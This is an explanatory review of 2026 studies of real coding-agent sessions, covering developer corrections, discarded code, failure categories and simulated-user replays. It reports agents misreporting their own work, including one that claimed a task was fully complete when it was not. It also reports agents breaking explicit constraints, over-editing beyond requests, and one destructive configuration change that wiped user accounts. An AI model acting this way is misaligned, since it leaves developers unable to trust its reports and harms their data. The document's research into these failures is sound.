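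Developers often interrupted the agent at a sensible moment. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent proposes a plan before it edits anything. Leaving that mode accounts for only 0.1% of all agent actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Developers had apparently read the plan and stopped the agent before it changed any code. In a simpler case, a developer asked for an update to a README file, saw the agent start running installation commands, stopped it and sent the same request again word for word.

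Pushback doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. The labelling instructions also counted changes of mind as corrections, and one of their examples was "on second thought, skip the tests". Developers changed their overall goal in 5 to 8% of sessions. Smaller changes of mind are probably more common, but Baumann and colleagues didn't count them separately.

The labels are also unreliable. Two people labelled 90 prompts as pushback or not, and they agreed on 85. Qwen matched the agreed human label on only 79 of 100 prompts. If most of its errors go in one direction, the true rate could be well above or below 46%.

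### Discarded code in successful sessions

Two other results from SWE-chat seem hard to reconcile. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, yet 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success. The first figure is

coding efficiency = agent-written lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote

Developers deleted about 30% of the agents' lines before committing, and the agents overwrote another 8% themselves.

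A successful session can produce a lot of discarded code. Suppose an agent writes 200 lines for a settings page, the developer dislikes the layout, and the agent replaces them with 200 new lines that the developer commits. The coding efficiency is 50%, but the developer has a working page. Other sessions need no code from the agent. The most common specific request was to explain existing code, and the efficiency figure excludes the quarter of sessions in which the developer wrote every committed line.

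A score of 50 is also a low standard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the sessions, and its instructions allowed it to give 50 to 69 when a significant part of the work was unfinished or had a known defect. The average score was 73.2.

The dataset probably omits many of the worst sessions. If a developer abandons the agent's work completely, there is no commit, so the session isn't included. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions ended this way and scored zero, the average score would fall to 58.6 and the share scoring at least 50 would fall from 87.5% to 70%.

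Code that developers keep isn't necessarily good. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all of the committed code, compared with 56% when they wrote some of it themselves. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by the agent, compared with 0.15 in commits that developers helped write. Developers who left the writing to the agent may have kept more of its code because they checked it less.

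### The wrong animation setting

One session scored 10 out of 100 because the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting. The developer corrected it several times, but the agent never checked whether it had the right setting before editing again. Edits can differ and still rest on the same wrong diagnosis, much like Llama 4 Scout's answers to the rectangle problem.

Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions and mostly found developers who had stopped the agent before it delivered anything and agents that had done something unrelated to the request, rather than loops like this.

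An agent that can measure its own results may notice such mistakes without a user pointing them out. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) records sessions in which agents simulated a material made of small spheres and could inspect a simulation while it was running. In two sessions, GPT-6.1-sol found that a wall that should have been moving had zero velocity, so it stopped the run and corrected the program that controlled the wall. Kimi K3 stopped a run after finding that each sphere touched only 1.85 others on average. In another session, the only one that did not finish, Kimi K3 never opened the software's documentation and lost five of its 12 submissions to invalid commands before it got a first result.

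### What the complaints were about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 5,785 came from an early version of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. The other 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. About 60% of all sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and the rest on the command line with agents such as Claude Code.

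GPT-5.4 read each session to record every failure the developer had objected to, with quotations as evidence. This produced 29,896 records. In a second pass, the same model discarded 46% of them because the evidence didn't support the claim. In some, it had claimed that the agent skipped work, when the log might not have shown that work. In others, it had criticised behaviour the developer never complained about.

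That left 16,118 failures. Two people checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine. They also read 30 whole sessions to see what the procedure had missed, and rated its completeness at 1.77 out of 2. The table shows the percentage of failures of each kind, and some failures belong to more than one kind.

| What the agent did | All | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
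| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Ran an invalid command | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Faulty code, which most laboratory experiments on critique loops measure, ranks only fourth among developers' complaints. The logs undercount it because developers often fix small bugs by hand without telling the agent. Even so, the results suggest that tests of whether a program works miss much of what developers complain about.

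The broken constraints include many cases of over-editing. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, but the agent turned it into a full migration procedure. Newer models still have trouble with users' particular requirements. In *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), simulated users, such as a shop owner who can't install software, added requirements as they went along. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it both completed the original task and satisfied the user in only 48 of 100 cases. The score is low partly because the team looked for tasks that a smaller model could solve until the user's requirements were added.

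In 44% of misunderstandings, the developer's request had left out something important. One developer asked whether a page could have pagination, meaning separate pages of results, and the agent added infinite scrolling. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page.

Inaccurate reports are especially a problem in a critique loop, because the developer relies on them to decide whether to ask for another round. One developer asked an agent to recheck every part of a task, and the agent replied that all ten parts were complete and the feature worked. The developer then replied with an error about a missing database column.

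Tang and colleagues found about one failure for every 20 user messages on the command line and one for every eight in code editors. Both rates are far below SWE-chat's 46%, probably mainly because the studies count differently. Tang and colleagues could count several complaints about the same problem as one failure, removed doubtful cases in a second pass, and didn't treat a developer's change of mind as a failure by the agent. The 46% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents get something wrong.

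### Who fixed the problems

A resolution is visible in the logs for only 9.33% of the failures. The outcome of the rest is unknown, and many may have been resolved, since developers who are satisfied with a fix often move on to the next request.

In 91.5% of the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The method exaggerates how much agents depend on developers, because Tang and colleagues recorded a failure only if the developer objected to it. This usually left out mistakes that the agent fixed first. Developers also took over more often than the logs show, because they can edit a file without mentioning it in the chat.

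Some corrections worked immediately. When one developer wanted to publish a new version of a program, the agent wrote a command that joined two steps with `&&`, which the developer's version of the PowerShell command line doesn't accept. The developer reported the error in a message that contained everything the agent needed to know, and the agent ran the steps separately.

Another developer's corrections came too late to prevent data loss. The developer wanted to let people log in without a password, and the agent made a configuration change that replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing data. The developer objected angrily, but the agent's next change would have deleted the accounts again. The agent wrote that it needed to "STOP touching the User Pool configuration entirely" only after that. The developer undid the changes, recovered what they could by hand, and told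 the agent to plan a repair without carrying it out.

About 90% of the 16,118 failures only wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust, 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 failures caused damage that was hard to reverse.

### The next session and the next year

When a session contained a failure, the next session on the same project also contained one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without a failure. Among consecutive sessions that both had failures, invalid commands followed invalid commands 4.1 times as often as expected by chance, and faulty code followed faulty code 1.6 times as often.

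Some of this probably reflects harder projects and more demanding developers, rather than problems left over from the previous session. But many causes remain in a new session. If a developer clears the conversation, as Anthropic advises, the computer will still use PowerShell, and the agent may repeat the same mistake unless someone adds a note to the project's standing instructions.

The number of failures per user message fell by about 0.008 each month between February 2025 and April 2026. Command-line sessions, which have fewer failures per message, became more common during this period, so the change in the sample may explain some of the decline. Tang and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for editors and the command line, but they report the mix of failures, not the overall rate.

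Within that mix, the share of faulty code and wrong diagnoses fell, while the share of broken constraints and inaccurate reports rose. The share of broken constraints rose in both settings. The rise in the share of inaccurate reports is less certain because it is not statistically significant in either setting alone. Neither kind of failure necessarily became more frequent, since the total was falling. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than following a developer's instructions or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure.

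The two releases of SWE-chat don't show a reliable trend either. Tang and colleagues cite figures from the first release, in which 44% of agent-written code survived and developers pushed back in 41% of turns. Both figures are higher in the second release, but it covers different projects and about three times as many sessions.

### Who appears in the logs

Everyone in these datasets chose to publish their sessions. They are mostly early users of new tools who work on public projects, and the problems may be different in companies' private code. SWE-chat has only 589 users, and about 16% of its sessions come from the project that develops Entire.

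The logs are also unsuitable for ranking models. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page, only one system answered each prompt, so there is no second answer to compare. Developers may also give their hardest problems to the model they trust most, which would make that model look worse. Tang and colleagues did not compare models. SpecStory doesn't record which model the developer used, and Claude models wrote 95% of the labelled replies in the team's SWE-chat data.

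Language models assigned nearly all the labels in both studies. GPT-5.4 agreed with human judgments 84% of the time on the kind of failure, but only 72% on its cause and 64% on how serious the damage was. The broad ranking of complaints is therefore more reliable than the explanations for them.

### What the user knows

A correction can only help if the user notices the fault and can explain it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating took into account how precise the user's instructions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user.

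Expertise here means knowing the subject, not knowing how to program. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by stating exactly which rules a script must follow and catching the special case it handles wrongly.

The table shows outcomes, in percent, for sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or an annoyed user. A verified success needed firm evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. An abandoned session failed and produced no code.

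| User | Verified success | At least partial success | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 4 | 60 | 19 |
| Expert | 15 | about 80 | 5–7 |

Partial success rose mostly between novices and intermediate users, and intermediate users did about as well as experts. This comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Occupation mattered less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

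These results fit the experiment by Yen and colleagues in which a critic who knew the requirements helped far more than one who didn't, but they are weaker evidence because Claude judged expertise from the same transcript that showed how the session went. A user whose session goes well may seem more competent, and a user who catches Claude's mistakes gets a higher expertise rating by definition. People also weren't assigned tasks at random, so the adjustments may have missed important differences. Anthropic doesn't know what happened to the code after the session.

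More corrections don't necessarily produce better results. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) compared a neutral simulated user with an "expert nitpicker", a more demanding one based on behaviour in SWE-chat. With the nitpicker, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash went through nearly twice as many exchanges, but the share of tasks they solved fell by three to seven percentage points. Kimi K2.6 gained one point. These differences are small, and a simulated expert may not correct an agent as usefully as a real one.

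### Replaying a session with another model

Sending the logged messages to a new model doesn't work, because each message responds to what the old model did. For example, a complaint that the agent committed its code too early makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything. Simulated users could avoid this problem and let several models attempt the same session.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) first turns the recorded session into a list of what the user wanted. Each item has criteria for satisfying the user and, where necessary, conditions for when the user would raise it. After every agent turn, a language model checks which items are complete and which ones the user would now raise, then writes the next message in the user's style.

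Kim and colleagues tested their simulator on 89 recorded sessions. A judge model rated how closely each simulated reply matched the real one, and the simulator averaged 53.2 out of 100, against 51.3 for a rival method that followed a script of the user's actual messages. The gap was larger when the agent behaved differently from the one in the recording. The researchers told one agent to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to and another to repeat them. With the simulator, the first agent did better in 66.3% of comparisons, against 55.6% with the scripted user, where 50% would mean no difference.

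The score for these comparisons includes the effort required from the user:

score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1)

Both message counts exclude the opening request. An agent that meets 80% of the goals after five follow-up messages scores 80 if the real user also sent five. If the agent needs nine messages instead, it scores 48.

Kim and colleagues then had five models work through 58 of the sessions. The table separates sessions where some requests depended on earlier events in the session, such as a failed test, from sessions where none did.

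| Model | Score, all sessions | Rank, no such requests | Rank, some such requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.0 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-6 Sol ranked first in sessions where no requests depended on events during the session, but fourth in sessions where some did. The best model depended on how the user worked with it, as in the coding tests by Yen and colleagues. But each model attempted each session only once, and only 23 sessions had requests that depended on events, so another run could change the ranking.

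The simulated users also made mistakes. In about half of the replays, they asked for work that the real user had never requested, such as running the checks again. Kim and colleagues showed 16 people replays of their own sessions, and the participants said 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Three noticed that the simulated user kept insisting on the same thing when they themselves would have stopped.

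The replays still changed what people thought of the agents. Before seeing the replays, participants predicted how three agents would rank. Afterwards, with the agents' names hidden, 14 of the 16 ranked them differently than they had predicted, and 12 said a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. Some cared about more than the finished code. One, for example, preferred the agent that "listened to what I had to say" to one that kept proposing its own ideas.
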